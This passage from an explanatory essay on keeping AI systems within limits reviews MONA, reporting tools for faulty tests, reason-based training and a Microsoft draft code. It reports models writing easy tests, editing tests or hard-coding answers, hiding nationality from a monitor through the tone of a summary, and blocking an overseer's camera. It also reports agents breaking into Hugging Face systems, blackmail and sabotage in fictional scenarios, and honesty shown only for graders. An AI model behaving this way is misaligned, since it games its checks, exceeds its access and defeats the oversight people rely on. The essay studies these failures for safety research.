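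Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only the current step and its rewards, while ordinary training also gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward. In ten training runs with each method, the ordinary model learned to write easy tests. It scored higher than the MONA model on the reward it was trained on, but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, to give it room to improve.

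The researchers also used the loan task described earlier, in which one step summarises an application and the next decides on it. The applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality did so every time. Over five runs, MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, while ordinary training scored higher than that. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

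A model can comply with a limit on what it says and still do what the limit was meant to prevent. In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The ordinary model still didn't mention it, but continued to discriminate by conveying it through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already inclined to avoid the subject before this training.

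In a toy grid that allowed longer plans, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn about 2 points, and the extra point outweighs the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's judgement, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it finished the task without learning to block the camera.

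In MONA, the approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected outputs. The agent still has a reason to make its proposals sound better than they are.

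The drawback of MONA is that the system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for present ones. MONA removes one source of incentives to get around a limit, but it doesn't make respecting the limit a goal. A model that already had some other goal might still carry out a multi-step plan to achieve that goal.

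### Offering a permitted way out

Some agents cheat when an honest attempt cannot succeed. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) cites a security evaluation at OpenAI in which agents were given tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the fault, and ended up breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

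Gomez tested whether letting models report faulty tests would reduce cheating. She gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. The models had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against editing the tests or hard-coding answers, both, or neither. Each model tried each problem five times under each condition, for 360 attempts per condition. The table shows how often the models cheated.

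| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The tool and the policy seem to reduce cheating independently. The tool alone reduced the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.1 and the policy alone by 4.1. If the effects were independent, using both would reduce the odds by a factor of about 8.8, and the measured factor was 9.2. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt not to cheat lowered the rate only to 16.9%.

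Agents given a way out did not seem to use it to avoid hard work, which is the usual worry. Models with both the tool and the policy solved 52.5% of the problems, compared with 50.6% for models with neither, and there was no detectable difference in cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported most often, spent longer on the attempts in which it filed a report. Compared with monitoring alone, the reports also raised by about 10 percentage points the share of attempts in which someone reading the record would learn of the fault.

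Six of the eight models stopped cheating when they had both measures. The 19 remaining cases all came from two Gemini models, and one of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither. Fifteen of the 19 involved editing the test files. Gomez counted any such edit as cheating, even when the submitted solution was correct, so some of these may have been attempts to repair a broken test. The averages depend heavily on the choice of problems, since the rate of cheating without either measure ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. The study left out six other models because they rarely cheated to begin with.

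Most of these models would evidently give up cheating when they had another way to respond to a broken test. Yet a model without the tool could have described the fault in its submitted answer, and many cheated instead. Either they cared little about reporting the fault, or they didn't realise that anyone wanted to know about it.

### Teaching the reasons for a limit

Developers can also try to change what a model pursues. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In fictional scenarios, the model acted as a company's agent and had a strong goal that it could pursue by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which an assistant refused to do wrong. The figures are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

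| Further training | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two training sets both showed the assistant behaving well and differed mainly in whether it explained itself. Adding the explanations led to a much larger improvement than the refusals alone.

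The advice data was less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Its effect depended on the quality of the answers. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no training. But rewriting can improve both the advice and the reasons for it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

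Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in these audits overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included the test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had newer training.

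The models' explanations also changed. Before the training, a model that chose blackmail might write that this was an ethical grey area and that its main goal was to serve American interests. Afterwards, a model in the same scenario wrote that having this goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it", and that how it pursued its goals mattered. At least in these explanations, the outcome goal had become a history goal.

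Like the three broken vases, examples of good behaviour fit many different limits, and a model's background knowledge helps determine which one it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about how the models should behave, then on the usual examples. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

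Teaching a model reasons gives no guarantee like the quantilizer's, and writing and checking the data takes a lot of work. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning also aimed to make the model harmless. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

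### Ranking the limit above the task

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

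This differs from a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. If finishing a task earns 10 points and breaking a rule loses 8, an agent that maximises its score will break the rule whenever it has no other way to finish. Under the draft's ranking, the agent first rejects every plan that breaks a rule, then compares the scores of the rest. If no plans are left, it stops, even if finishing the task would earn 1,000 points.

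Strictly ranking rules above the goal works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any useful action has a small chance of breaking a rule, so an agent that put avoiding violations above everything else would do almost nothing useful. In practice, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which brings back some of the weighing that the ranking was supposed to remove. The ranking also doesn't prevent bad plans that no written rule covers.

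A rule of this kind makes failure an acceptable result, much as Gomez's reporting tool does. But the model still has to follow the rule, and Kimi K3 sometimes broke a written rule that it evidently understood. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, so there are no results on whether its models would do better. If their training still rewarded only finished tasks, the reward would conflict with the code, because a model that followed the rule and failed the task would get no reward.

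### Testing whether a system has adopted a limit

An observer can test whether a limit has become part of what a system pursues by removing whatever enforces it and checking whether the system still respects it. A driver who obeys the speed limit only because of cameras will speed up once they are switched off, but a mountaineer whose goal is to climb the mountain will refuse a helicopter ride even when nobody is watching.

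*Teaching Claude Why* provides the best evidence among these methods that a model can adopt a limit, because the effects of training carried over to situations quite unlike those in the training. Some other results suggest the adoption was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. The limits seem to be tied partly to the Claude character, and a model may not always act as that character.

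A model could also have learned that Anthropic's graders like careful ethical reasoning. It would then do well in both the scenarios and the audits as long as it believed a grader might be involved. Similarly, the late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promises only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

To check why the model trained on advice keeps to the limit, researchers could give two copies of it opposite beliefs about what graders reward, as in the o3 experiment. If only the copy that believed graders reward restraint refused to use blackmail, the model would be keeping to the limit as a means to a good score. If both copies refused, that explanation would be much harder to defend.
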